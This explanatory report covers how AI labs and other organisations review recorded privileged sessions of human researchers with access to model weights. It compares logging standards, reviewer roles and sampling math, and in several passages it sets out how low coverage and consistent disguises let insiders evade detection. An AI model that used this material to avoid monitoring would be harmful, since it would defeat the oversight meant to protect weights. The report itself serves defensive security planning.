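# Reviewing Recorded Privileged Sessions: Who Watches, What Gets Missed and What It Costs

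## What does it mean to review a recorded privileged session?

Reviewing a recorded privileged session means examining a record of what a trusted person did on a sensitive computer system and judging whether the work was proper. Software companies sell tools that record system administrators for this purpose. AI developers face the same task with researchers who work directly on unreleased models.

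The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone who is authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. A privileged session is a period in which such a person works with access that could do serious harm. The main case here is a researcher with a notebook attached to the weights of an unreleased model. A notebook is a document, usually open in a web browser, in which the researcher writes short blocks of code called cells, runs them one at a time and sees each result underneath. A separate process called a kernel executes the code. *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) describes the server behind the most familiar notebooks as a browser interface that can reach arbitrary files and run arbitrary code. If that interface has access to the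 weights, the researcher can study, alter or copy the model from the same window. Studying and copying the weights also share some commands, since both require loading them first.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that encode what it can do. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, someone who has obtained them needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. After that, nobody can restrict or monitor how the model is used. RAND counts at least one leading model of its time as "irreversibly leaked".

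Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have such access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also points out that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so a narrower interface would often be enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable state attackers, bans interactive coding environments wherever code directly touches the most sensitive weights. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. A lab that followed the draft would have no such notebook sessions to review. The need for review also extends beyond researchers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*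 (2025) proposes monitored, time-limited sessions for a company's own auditors when they examine weights and system logs.

### Logs, recordings and live viewing

An audit log is a list of discrete events. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its catalogue of security controls, asks that each entry show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who was involved. An investigator can learn from such a log that a particular researcher opened a particular file at 14:02. A session recording can be played back to show what the researcher did next. It may be a video of the screen, a transcript of keystrokes and commands, or both. The catalogue treats session capture as an addition to event logging, with its own technology and legal advice.

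In notebooks, an audit log can also serve as a transcript of the session. Livebook's *How to configure audit logs for code execution* describes entries that hold the time, the user and the exact code of every execution, so reading them in order shows everything the user ran. But a lab has to set up this logging. JupyterHub, a program that serves notebooks to groups of users, emits no events by default, according to its documentation page *Event logging and telemetry*, and an administrator must list each type to be recorded. A contributor to the discussion thread *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel* suggests adding code to the notebook server to intercept each request on its way from the browser to the kernel, but notes that this works only if users have no other route to the kernel.

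Every kind of recording leaves something out. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes a notebook logger that saves each piece of code before it runs, so it records even code that crashes the kernel, but it does not save the data or models that the code handles. According to SIMP's *Session Audit*, the manual for a system that records administrators' terminals as text, recording stops whenever the terminal stops displaying what the user types, which protects passwords. Bravura Security's *Planning session monitoring* covers a product that records keystrokes and video of the screen. To protect privacy, the product captures only the terminal by default, and with some tools a second simultaneous session appears as black rectangles. An administrator can lift the limit to catch a user who pastes sensitive text into an email, but the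 product then also records whatever else is on that user's screen.

Live viewing is a different activity from reviewing a recording. Bravura Security's product lets an auditor watch a colleague's session while it is under way, and Delinea's *Viewing Recorded Sessions* describes a near-real-time stream in a rival product. Watching live has one great advantage, the chance to intervene before the harm is complete. But it takes an hour of watching for every hour of work, with no way to skip the dull parts.

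### Three uses of a recording

The most familiar kind of review happens after an incident. If model weights turn up where they should not be, or a training run goes wrong suspiciously, investigators watch the recordings to find out who did what. They know roughly which system and which days matter, and they watch closely because they already have a reason to.

Another use is to satisfy an auditor or regulator. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page of NIST control texts for the US government's cloud-security programme, requires organisations to keep audit records both to support after-the-fact investigations and to meet regulatory and organisational requirements. An organisation can serve both purposes with an archive that nobody opens for years.

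Detecting misconduct that nobody yet suspects is much more demanding. No incident shows which recordings to check, so someone or something has to go through them routinely. The control texts treat this as a separate duty to review audit records at a set frequency for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, concerned about the load on systems, describes session capture as something to activate in well-defined situations, such as when a specific individual is suspected. That suits an investigation, but a lab that hopes to catch a researcher nobody suspects has to record everyone and then review the recordings. In practice, organisations watch only a small part of what they record.

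Delay hurts this use far more than the other two. A six-month-old recording can be fully useful to an investigator. But if a researcher copies weights out on Monday, a reviewer who watches the session that evening may still be in time to cut off access before the copying is finished. Weights are large (RAND puts frontier models at terabytes), and a careful thief might spread the copying over several sessions. A reviewer who watches the session months later will learn who did it, but no one can get the copy back. Delay matters less for sabotage, because a review can catch a planted flaw weeks later and still prevent harm if the lab hasn't yet relied on the model.

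### One review, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks for three hours with an unreleased model to compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The next morning, a reviewer opens the list of finished sessions. In Delinea's version, each row shows the user, the machine, the start time, the duration and any detected activity, such as a departure from the norm. The reviewer picks the researcher's session, perhaps because software flagged it, perhaps at random.

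The reviewer reads the stated purpose before looking at any code. Almost any command is proper for some project, so without the purpose the reviewer has little basis for judging the commands. The purpose here implies loading the model, feeding it two sets of requests, saving some measurements and drawing charts.

Then the reviewer skims the transcript for whatever does not fit, such as a network connection, a second model or a file written to an odd place. The parameters of a command matter as well as its name, because a copy command may be harmless or disastrous depending on the destination. The Canadian catalogue's control on privileged commands therefore calls for analysis of each command together with its parameters. In a study of ordinary notebook work, *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time*, Titov, Grotov and colleagues (2025) logged 20 students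 and professionals as they worked on data-analysis and machine-learning tasks. An automatic classifier put only 0.1% of the logged events under saving results. Each write to disk would stand out if research on weights were similar, though it probably involves more saving than that. Either way, a reviewer can search for every write in seconds.

In this session, the search finds a line that writes a variable called "out" to a shared folder. The variable could hold the measurements or a slice of the weights, but the transcript contains only its name. The reviewer therefore finds the cell that defined it and, if its contents are still unclear, replays the video around that moment to see what was on the screen. A more thorough method is to run the code again. Titov and colleagues built a tool that repeats a logged notebook's actions in a fresh, isolated environment, so that an analyst can inspect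 its state at each step. If the session used unreleased weights, the reviewer needs the same weights and comparable hardware to rerun it, which makes the reviewer another privileged user whose session should be reviewed.

Asking the researcher is often the quickest remedy. The researcher may explain that the file holds averaged measurements for a colleague, and the reviewer can check its size and contents. If the evidence already points to theft, the reviewer should go straight to the investigators, because a question would warn the researcher.

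Finally, the reviewer records a verdict of proper, improper, or unresolved and passed on, with their name and reasons. "Proper" verdicts are worth recording too, because the next reviewer can then see that the pattern has an innocent explanation. Over time, the verdicts also show how often the flags are wrong.

### Why video takes longer than text

Review time depends heavily on the form of the recording. Titov and colleagues collected a little over 100 hours of work, in which participants ran cells 9,207 times, or about 270 times per three-hour session. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each run (a guess, and a fast pace for unfamiliar code), the transcript of a three-hour session takes about 23 minutes to read. Much of it is repetition. In 39% of cases, participants ran the same cell again next, with an average of about 13% of it changed. A viewer that showed only the changes would shorten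 the reading further.

The video of the same session lasts three hours. Watching it at four times normal speed still takes 45 minutes, and scrolling code is hard to read at that rate. If the user spends twenty minutes thinking or waiting for a large model to load, that adds twenty minutes to the video but no lines to the transcript. A reviewer also cannot search a plain video for a file name. Delinea's product addresses this by using AI to transcribe and analyse the video, which in effect turns it back into text.

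These figures come from set tasks with no sensitive model involved, so the pace of real research on weights may differ. Slower experiments would mean fewer runs per hour, which would widen the gap between the two forms. Video is still useful where the transcript is unclear, as with the variable called "out".

### Base rates and errors

Labs are unlikely to read every transcript carefully, so they need a way to decide which sessions or alerts get human attention, and in what order. Security staff call this triage. How well it works depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

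Imagine 1,000 sessions, of which ten are harmful, and a piece of software that flags the ones it scores as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the software flags, eight out of ten or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, 99 out of 990 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, eight out of 107 or about 7%. More than nine in ten flagged sessions are harmless, because harmless sessions so outnumber harmful ones. A buyer who hears "catches 80%, with a 10% false-positive rate" may well expect most flagged sessions to be harmful.

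Review coverage is the share of recorded sessions that a person examines. Reviewer sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer who examines a harmful session recognises it as harmful. If reviewers examine all 107 flagged sessions, coverage is just under 11%. If their sensitivity is 75%, they will on average recognise six of the eight harmful sessions that were flagged. Four of the original ten then go undetected, including the two that the software didn't flag.

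### An example lab

To give these quantities a realistic scale, we assume a lab with 200 researchers, each of whom holds one three-hour privileged session on each of 250 working days a year. That makes 50,000 sessions and 150,000 hours of recording a year, and watching it all at normal speed would occupy dozens of full-time staff. We also assume that five of the sessions are harmful.

All of these figures are assumptions, not data from a real company. Two hundred people is far more than the stricter of RAND's experts would allow. With 20 researchers on the same schedule, the lab would have 5,000 sessions a year. The figure of five has the least support because it isn't based on any measured rate of misconduct. A real lab might go years with none, or one person might be responsible for all five.

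In this lab, one session in 10,000 is harmful, a hundredth of the base rate in the table. Software with the same 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate would catch four of the five harmful sessions and also flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

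## Who watches the recordings, and what do the rules require?

The example lab could comply with several well-known security rules and still leave nearly all of its 50,000 recordings unopened. Those rules require an organisation to be able to record sessions, or to review its logs on a schedule, but none specifies how many recordings a person must watch.

### What the US catalogue of controls requires

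NIST's catalogue of security requirements, SP 800-53, covers recording and review in separate controls. AU-14, the session audit control, requires an organisation to let certain staff record, view, hear or log what happens in a user's session. The organisation chooses the staff and the circumstances. Optional additions cover recording from system start-up and watching a session remotely in real time. A lab that recorded every notebook session but never reviewed the recordings would still comply with AU-14 and these additions.

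AU-6 separately requires an organisation to review audit records, report what it finds and adjust the level of review when credible information changes the risk. But NIST lets the organisation decide how often to review, what kinds of activity to look for and who receives the findings. A lab could therefore choose to review its records once a year and still have an AU-6 policy, at least on paper.

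Regulators and customers sometimes set the values that a control leaves open. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud-security programme, used to require audit record review "at least weekly", and myctrl.tools' reference page *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting* still lists that value. In the 2026 version of its catalogue, FedRAMP assigns no frequency to AU-6. It now treats this review as a form of vulnerability detection and refers providers to its separate rules on that subject.

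Even a weekly rule would require little review. The example lab produces about 1,000 sessions a week. An analyst could check the top ten alerts on a dashboard every Monday and sign the form. The lab could then report that it reviews its audit records weekly, although a person had looked at no more than 1% of the sessions.

FedRAMP also groups controls into baselines, the sets that a cloud service needs for a given class of authorisation. AU-6 is in the baselines for Classes B, C and D. AU-14 is in none of them, so the baselines don't require a cloud company to record sessions. They also leave out AU-6(8), which requires a full-text analysis of privileged commands on a separate system and is the control in the catalogue closest to reading a notebook transcript. The Class D baseline has much more on combining records, such as matching them against data on who entered the building.

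A lab's internal research systems would usually fall outside this programme, which covers cloud services for US agencies. The catalogue still matters to labs because other standards build on it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for instance, is written as amendments to SP 800-53.

### Daily review in the card industry

Companies that handle payment cards face a much tighter timetable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires them to review certain logs at least once a day, including holidays, according to its guidance. The daily review covers all security events and the logs of every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, of other critical systems, and of security equipment such as intrusion detectors. For less important systems, the company sets the interval through a documented risk analysis.

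The daily rule applies to all the listed logs, not just a sample, but software does most of the reviewing. According to the guidance, the volume of data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems, and since 31 March 2025 companies have had to use automated mechanisms. Typically a tool gathers the logs, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and picks out events for people to check. The company must then follow up the anomalies. How many events reach a person depends largely on how the company has tuned the tool.

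Compliance assessors read the company's policies, examine the documented results of past reviews, observe the process and interview staff. This lets them establish that reviews take place. But none of the testing procedures for log review requires the assessor to plant a suspicious event to see whether anyone notices it, so a company whose tool flags the wrong things could pass year after year.

AI labs would do well to copy one of the newer requirements. Companies must now detect and promptly respond to failures of their log-review mechanisms, just as they would if a firewall failed. Suppose the example lab's script for selecting sessions to review stops working after a software update. The reviewers' queue would be empty, as it might be in a quiet month, and about 4,000 sessions would go unreviewed. An alarm on the review process would reveal the fault on the first day.

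The card standard covers audit logs, not screen recordings. If a lab logs every cell a researcher runs, a similar rule would cover the whole transcript, since software can go through that much text daily. The rule wouldn't cover the video or require anyone to read a session from beginning to end.

### Monitoring on classified networks

US agencies collect far more about the people who use their classified networks. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a set of control specifications from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), traces the requirements to a 2011 executive order that made agencies set up insider threat programmes. A 2012 White House memorandum required them to monitor and audit user activity on classified networks. Another, in 2014, dealt partly with the particular risks of privileged users.

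The official term is user activity monitoring (UAM). *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), explains that an agency must be able to capture keystrokes, screen images and the full content of applications such as email and chat, and to track documents even after someone has renamed or moved them. The agency must also be able to attribute all of this to a specific user. The monitoring applies "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". An agency that used all these capabilities would have a more complete record of a privileged session than most of the commercial products described earlier can provide.

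The requirements on review are looser. According to the bulletin, agencies should feed the data into a system that can identify anomalous behaviour. ODNI's (2021) revision of the government's minimum standards calls for monitoring on all classified networks and for a central capability to review, analyse and respond to incoming information. An agency could satisfy that wording with a large staff or a very small one. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) describes programmes ranging from a single dedicated manager supported by a working group to hubs with dozens of officers.

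The overlays list both AU-14 and the full-text analysis of privileged commands, so the classified regime includes the two controls that the cloud baselines omit. Neither control includes a parameter for the share of sessions that a person must examine, and the bulletin and the minimum standards don't mention such a share either. Individual agencies may have quotas in unpublished internal instructions. Among the public rules described so far, only the card standard has anything like a coverage requirement, and a company can meet most of it with software.

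### Guidance written for AI labs

RAND's weights report comes closest to a rule on reviewing what researchers do. It defines five security levels, each intended to withstand a more capable class of attacker. At the second level, a lab records all sensitive interactions, including direct access to the weights and access to any code that can reach them. The records go into a store that accepts additions but no edits, and the lab must be able to review them.

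At the third level, RAND calls for "ongoing manual monitoring" of sensitive interactions, with samples drawn either at random or "intelligently", which presumably means concentrating on the riskier ones. Software also checks for anomalies such as a jump in the volume of data or an unusually long connection. The requirement for human review goes further than anything in the general rules, but it sets no sampling rate, so the example lab could arguably meet it by examining either one session a month or half of all its sessions.

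Two other measures at that level affect how much the sampling has to achieve. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay, which should stop some misconduct before it is recorded. The lab also tells employees that it monitors interactions with the weights, to deter misconduct. Deterrence depends on what researchers believe about the monitoring, so a lab that announces it and then reviews almost nothing may deter people only until they learn that the reviewers never contact anyone.

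RAND's fourth level is stricter about software. The lab must be able to recognise every communication with the protected system as one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. Once staff understand the new behaviour, they either add it to the set or treat it as a breach. This could work well for a service that answers customers' queries in the same format each time. It suits exploratory research badly, because much of a researcher's job is trying new things, and each new experiment might raise an alert.

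*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended these levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Insights are harder to guard because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. At the third of the new levels, a lab uses behaviour analytics, software that learns each user and account's usual pattern and raises an alert when someone departs from it. The lab also grants administrative access only for short periods and records all use of it for review.

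The third level also includes random checks on employees. Staff inspect workspaces, device use and the handling of sensitive papers to verify the physical security that software can't monitor, and they track the results over time to find recurring problems. A lab could apply the same method to recorded sessions, and it is a little surprising that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it only to physical security.

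At the fourth level, monitoring extends well beyond the computer to an insider-risk surveillance programme that combines building-entry logs with information about travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of employees' communications. A designated security team reviews significant deviations. This information could help session reviewers, who might judge a large file written at 2 a.m. differently if they knew the researcher had just made an undeclared trip. Collecting it is also highly intrusive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as conditional, meaning that it sets out what a lab would probably need against a given adversary and leaves the lab to decide whether the protection is worthwhile.

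In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab assign each position one of five sensitivity levels and monitor staff accordingly. People at the lowest levels would face periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while custodians of the weights would face "intensive monitoring of compartmented system interactions". The draft leaves the monitoring techniques and the thresholds for action to a separate document. Its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so detailed rules on review may follow.

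A lab could adapt one of the draft's rules on human review to recorded sessions. The rule covers data arriving from outside, which software screens for content designed to corrupt AI models. People must then review what the software quarantines, and Thiergart and colleagues let the lab choose between reviewing all of it and reviewing "a sample sufficient to validate detection effectiveness". That wording doesn't give a percentage either, but a lab could work out a sample size from the stated purpose. For recorded sessions, the lab would review enough of them to know how well the flagging software performs. The sample would have to include sessions the software did not flag, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged ones can't learn what it misses.

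The draft also relies on live observation. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms where staff can handle the most sensitive information. The second person can object on the spot to a strange device or an unexplained transfer, but can't follow every command on a colleague's screen.

### What the labs disclose

Senior security staff from the leading labs helped to shape the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind, while noting that the thanks don't imply endorsement. So people in charge of security at these companies have at least thought about graduated monitoring of researchers, though their involvement doesn't show what monitoring the companies do.

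In their own publications, the labs say more about who can get access than about who checks how they use it. In a 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to the storage for research weights needs approval from more than one person. It said it also had detective controls behind these barriers, but was deliberately withholding the details. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stronger security standard describes two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks ties its security recommendations to the levels in the RAND report. None of the three documents gives the share of researchers' sessions that the company reviews.

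Some secrecy is reasonable, because a thief who knew which commands trigger a flag could avoid them. A coverage rate is much less useful to a thief, because knowing that reviewers examine 3% of sessions would only help them weigh the odds of being caught. A lab could tell an outside auditor or a regulator the rate at almost no risk, and could probably publish it if it were high enough to deter people. A very low rate would be embarrassing and might encourage a thief.

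### How much do organisations review in practice?

No organisation appears to have published a measurement of what share of recorded privileged sessions is reviewed, although the figure would be easy to produce. A company that stores recordings in a central system could count how many it made last year and how many anyone opened, excluding those opened for a couple of seconds by mistake or only because of an incident. Until someone does this for a range of companies, nobody can say what a normal rate is.

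Police body cameras offer the best documented comparison. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Axon, a leading supplier of the cameras, held more than 100 petabytes of footage, though that figure doesn't measure how much anyone has watched. In New York, an outside monitor of the police was able to review a couple of thousand videos a year out of nearly five million, which is about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. At the same rate, reviewers at the example lab would examine 20 of its 50,000 sessions a year.

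The New York figure covers only the videos that the monitor's team could review. Supervisors, prosecutors and defence lawyers watch others, so total coverage must be higher. A frequently repeated estimate is that police forces review less than 1% of footage. It comes from the co-founder of a vendor, who has a commercial interest in a large backlog. The estimate may be right, but it deserves less weight than an independent count.

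Some differences between police video and research sessions favour the lab. It has 200 people to watch rather than tens of thousands, and its recordings can include searchable text, whereas someone usually has to watch and listen to a street encounter. If unreleased weights are worth as much as the labs believe, a lab can also afford to spend far more on each session than a police force can on each traffic stop. A well-funded lab could therefore reach a much higher rate than 0.04%.

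Reviewing only a small share of recordings is more dangerous for a lab than for a police force. An officer who uses too much force usually has a victim who can complain and give the date and place. Nobody is in that position when a researcher copies model weights, so the lab can't rely on complaints to direct reviewers to the right recording. The researcher may also have spent weeks planning how to make the theft look like ordinary work. Labs and police forces both face the further risk that people who can influence which recordings an audit covers will game it.

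The police figures are best read as a warning that review falls behind recording by default. Recording costs little once the equipment is in place, and the volume of recordings grows automatically with the amount of work, but review capacity grows only when somebody hires more reviewers or gives them better tools.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Most rules leave the choice of reviewer open. In its discussion of AU-6, reproduced on myctrl.tools, NIST suggests that findings might go to the incident response team, the help desk, or the security or privacy office, and it allows another organisation to do the review if the first one can't. At an AI lab, the practical candidates are security staff, the people who run the research systems, managers and internal auditors, all of whom have some reason to overlook problems.

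Security staff are the usual reviewers, and the fourth level of the insights framework assumes that they fill this role. They know how attackers behave and don't depend on the success of any research project. But they often sit beside the administrators of the recording system, who have privileged sessions too. Reviewers may be reluctant to accuse these colleagues, who may also be able to delete the evidence. FedRAMP's Class C and D baselines address part of this problem by allowing only a subset of privileged users to manage logging.

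Reviewers also have an incentive to close cases quickly. Questioning a researcher who turns out to have an innocent explanation uses up the reviewer's time and goodwill, but if the reviewer approves a harmful session, quite possibly nobody will ever find out.

Security staff may also lack the knowledge to judge research code. The government's programmes face a similar problem, since their staff have to combine security data with legal, personnel and intelligence matters. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, agencies cope by having specialists from different offices train one another and new staff shadow an experienced colleague. The Center does not require a set curriculum or frequency of training. A lab could similarly have researchers teach the security team what normal work on weights looks like.

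The people who run the research systems, often researchers themselves, understand the work best. They can quickly tell whether an experiment needs to save 40 gigabytes. But they may have approved the access themselves, a long investigation could delay their own projects, and they'll be inclined to accept a plausible story from a friend. A lab could reduce this risk by using reviewers from unrelated research projects, but that can conflict with keeping secrets in compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments central to protecting insights, and at their highest level, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in no others. A reviewer who read sessions from every compartment would know more than almost anyone in the company and would be an obvious target for a spy. If each compartment had its own reviewer, nobody would see a pattern that ran across several.

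Managers know what each researcher should be working on and may notice a change in behaviour before any software does. But they depend on their team's output, and misconduct in the team reflects on them. This went badly in the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who worked in IT at an intelligence unit and posted classified documents online. The US Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that people in the unit had known of several occasions on which he looked at intelligence he had no need to see. Some of those who knew the most deliberately kept the details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that earlier reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months.

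The same report found that nobody controlled or monitored print jobs in the unit, and that night-shift staff could print large amounts of classified material without detection. The Teixeira case is therefore better evidence about missing records and silent colleagues than about recordings that nobody opened. Reviewers can't find misconduct that was never recorded, and a lab with excellent notebook logs may have a similar gap at the printer or on a neighbouring system. The case also fits a pattern that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center has noted in espionage cases, in which colleagues have often disclosed only after an arrest that they had noticed something suspicious. Some hadn't recognised its importance, while others didn't want to be known as a "snitch".

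Managers with access to recordings could also misuse them. A researcher gathering evidence to report a safety problem may open unusual files and copy documents, which can look like theft on a screen. An employer who wanted to silence that researcher could use the recording as a pretext. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, many agencies stress that staff must not use insider threat work to retaliate against whistleblowers, and several require reviewers to consult whistleblower and privacy specialists during an inquiry. The US Department of Defense also commits its insider threat programme to complying with whistleblower protections (DoD, 2024). A lab should have such a rule before it starts reviewing sessions, because few people will trust one written during a dispute.

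Internal auditors have the most independence, at least where they report to the board rather than to the head of research or security. They would lose some of it by reviewing sessions every day, since they could no longer judge the reviews impartially. They are better placed to check the reviewers' work. An auditor could take a random sample of sessions that reviewers had found proper, give them to a new reviewer without the original verdicts, and compare the results.

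A lab can combine these people so that no single conflict of interest decides a case. For the researcher who wrote a variable called "out" to a shared folder, a security analyst would open a case and ask what the variable contained. A researcher from an unrelated project, with permission to see that material, would judge whether averaged measurements could plausibly take up so much space. The first researcher's manager would confirm the purpose of the work but have no say in the verdict. If the analyst closed the case, an auditor might reopen it months later, and the analyst would know this from the start.

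## How much can a sample of sessions catch?

Analysts, researchers and auditors will have time to review only some of a lab's sessions, however the lab divides the work among them. The simplest way to choose which sessions to review is at random, and a short calculation then gives the chance of catching something.

Take a single harmful session. Reviewers pick it with probability f, the review coverage. If they pick it, they recognise the harm with probability s, their sensitivity. They therefore catch it with probability f·s and miss it with probability 1 − f·s. If there are k harmful sessions, they miss every one of them with probability (1 − f·s)^k, so the chance that they catch at least one is:

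1 − (1 − f·s)^k

The example lab has 50,000 sessions a year, of which five are harmful. The table gives the chance of catching at least one of the five, first for a perfect reviewer and then for one who recognises 70% of the harmful sessions they examine. The 70% is an assumption, but it is safer than assuming perfection because people overlook rare things.

| Coverage | Sessions reviewed | Perfect reviewer | 70% sensitivity |
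|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 41% | 30% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 67% | 53% |
| 37% | 18,500 | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 97% | 88% |

At 2% coverage, or four sessions every working day, even a perfect reviewer has less than a one-in-ten chance of catching at least one of the five harmful sessions. A 90% chance requires reviewing about 37% of sessions with a perfect reviewer, or 53% at the lower sensitivity. If the lab has only one harmful session in the year, the chance of catching it at 2% coverage is 2% with a perfect reviewer and 1.4% at the lower sensitivity.

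The chance of catching at least one of five harmful sessions depends on the share of all sessions that reviewers examine. This differs from an opinion poll, where accuracy depends mainly on how many people answer, so 1,000 people can stand in for a whole country. A lab therefore has another reason to limit access, since fewer sessions would mean that reviewers could examine a larger share of them. With 20 researchers instead of 200, the same 1,000 reviews would cover 20% of the sessions, and the chance would rise from 9.6% to 67% even if the number of harmful sessions stayed at five.

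The formula assumes that a reviewer who misses one harmful session has an independent chance of catching the next. But a thief who has found a disguise that works will use it every time. Suppose 70% sensitivity means that reviewers always recognise seven out of ten methods of theft and never recognise the other three. At 2% coverage, the chance of catching the thief is then 6.7%, close to the formula's 6.8%. At full coverage, it is 70%, while the formula gives 99.8%. Past a certain point, a lab therefore gains more from having better reviewers than from having them watch more sessions.

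The formula also treats each pick as independent, but a lab that reviews exactly 1,000 sessions won't pick the same one twice. The exact version uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives this version for shipments of live animals, with an extension for tests that miss some infections. If reviewers examine n of N sessions, the chance that they pick none of the k harmful ones is C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the example lab, the results of the two versions differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

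The exact formula is worth using when reviewers examine a large share of a small group. If a project has 20 sessions, three of them harmful, and reviewers examine ten, the simple formula gives an 87.5% chance of including at least one harmful session, and the exact one gives 89.5%. Because the simple formula errs on the cautious side, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* recommends the equivalent shortcut when the size of an animal population is unknown, although this requires a slightly larger sample (332 instead of 313 in the paper's example).

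### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 random sessions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all sessions were harmful, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, after n clean results, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the example lab, 0.3% is about 150 harmful sessions, thirty times the assumed number. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the harmful sessions they examine, the upper limit rises to about 214.

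Veterinary scientists have the same problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual solution. The scientists choose a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate they would expect if the disease were present, and calculate the chance that their testing would have detected it at that rate. They can often justify a design prevalence well above zero because infections spread. A theft of model weights doesn't spread, and a single theft may do all the damage. If the lab sets its design prevalence at five sessions in 50,000, it needs to review about 22,500 sessions for a 95% chance of detection, even with perfect reviewers.

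Meletis and colleagues distinguish this chance from the probability that the population is free of disease, which also depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose a security chief thinks there is a 10% chance that the year contains five harmful sessions and a 90% chance that it contains none. After 1,000 clean reviews, the 10% should fall to 9.1%. The chief can truthfully tell the board that the reviews found no misconduct, but this should barely change the board's estimate of whether any occurred.

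### Common faults

Small random samples work much better for common faults. For its *Review of Los Angeles Police Department’s Gang Enforcement Detail Stops* (2026), the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General took a random sample of 300 stops from May and September 2023 and watched all the available video. Officers failed to switch on a body camera before making contact in 199 of the 716 cases where they should have, or 27.8%. The margin of error is roughly three percentage points, perhaps a little more because officers at the same stop may make the same mistake. Officers offered a business card to only 13 of the 482 people who should have been offered one, so the sample was large enough to show that they were ignoring that rule.

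The same staff also looked for stops that officers never reported, which were rarer. They checked all 10,469 videos from gang officers that did not begin within five minutes of a reported stop. Eight videos, from six incidents, showed what may have been unreported stops. A random sample of 300 of the 10,469 would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the eight. Even the full search could find only stops that a camera had recorded. All eight videos came from dashboard cameras that switched on automatically when the officers used their flashing lights.

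In New York, the police monitor's team sees only a tiny share of the videos. Its audits have still been enough to estimate that officers failed to report between 27% and 41% of stops in recent years, according to social scientists writing in the policy journal Vital City.

If researchers at a lab save files to unapproved folders in 5% of sessions, reviewers who check 1,000 random sessions can expect to find about 50 cases and estimate the true rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The lab can then fix the training or the folder permissions, but it will still know almost nothing about theft.

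### When one person offends repeatedly

The formula gives the same answer whether five people each misuse one session or one person misuses five. A repeat offender is easier to deal with, since reviewers who catch one session can pull all of that person's other recordings. Each further offence also increases k, which raises the chance of detection. A researcher who breaks the rules in 50 of their 250 sessions has a 64% chance of being caught at least once at 2% coverage, assuming perfect reviewers.

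The lab could spread its 1,000 reviews evenly, with five random sessions from each of its 200 researchers, instead of drawing them all from one pool. This is a form of stratified sampling, which divides the sessions into groups and samples each group separately. The chance of catching the researcher with 50 bad sessions rises slightly, to 68%. For a researcher with five bad sessions, it stays just under 10%.

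Spreading reviews across researchers helps more when the lab can do fewer of them. If it did only 200 a year and picked the sessions at random from one pool, about 73 of the 200 researchers would go unreviewed, whereas one review each would reach everyone. A random draw left similar gaps in Los Angeles. The inspector general's office chose a fairly large sample, hoping to include as many of the city's 21 police areas as possible, but the sample included nobody from six of them.

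Concentrating reviews on a few people is the worst arrangement, although a reviewer who already understands a project reads its sessions faster. If the lab picks 50 researchers and reviews 20 sessions from each, it has only a 25% chance of picking the offender, so the chance of catching them drops from 68% to about 25%.

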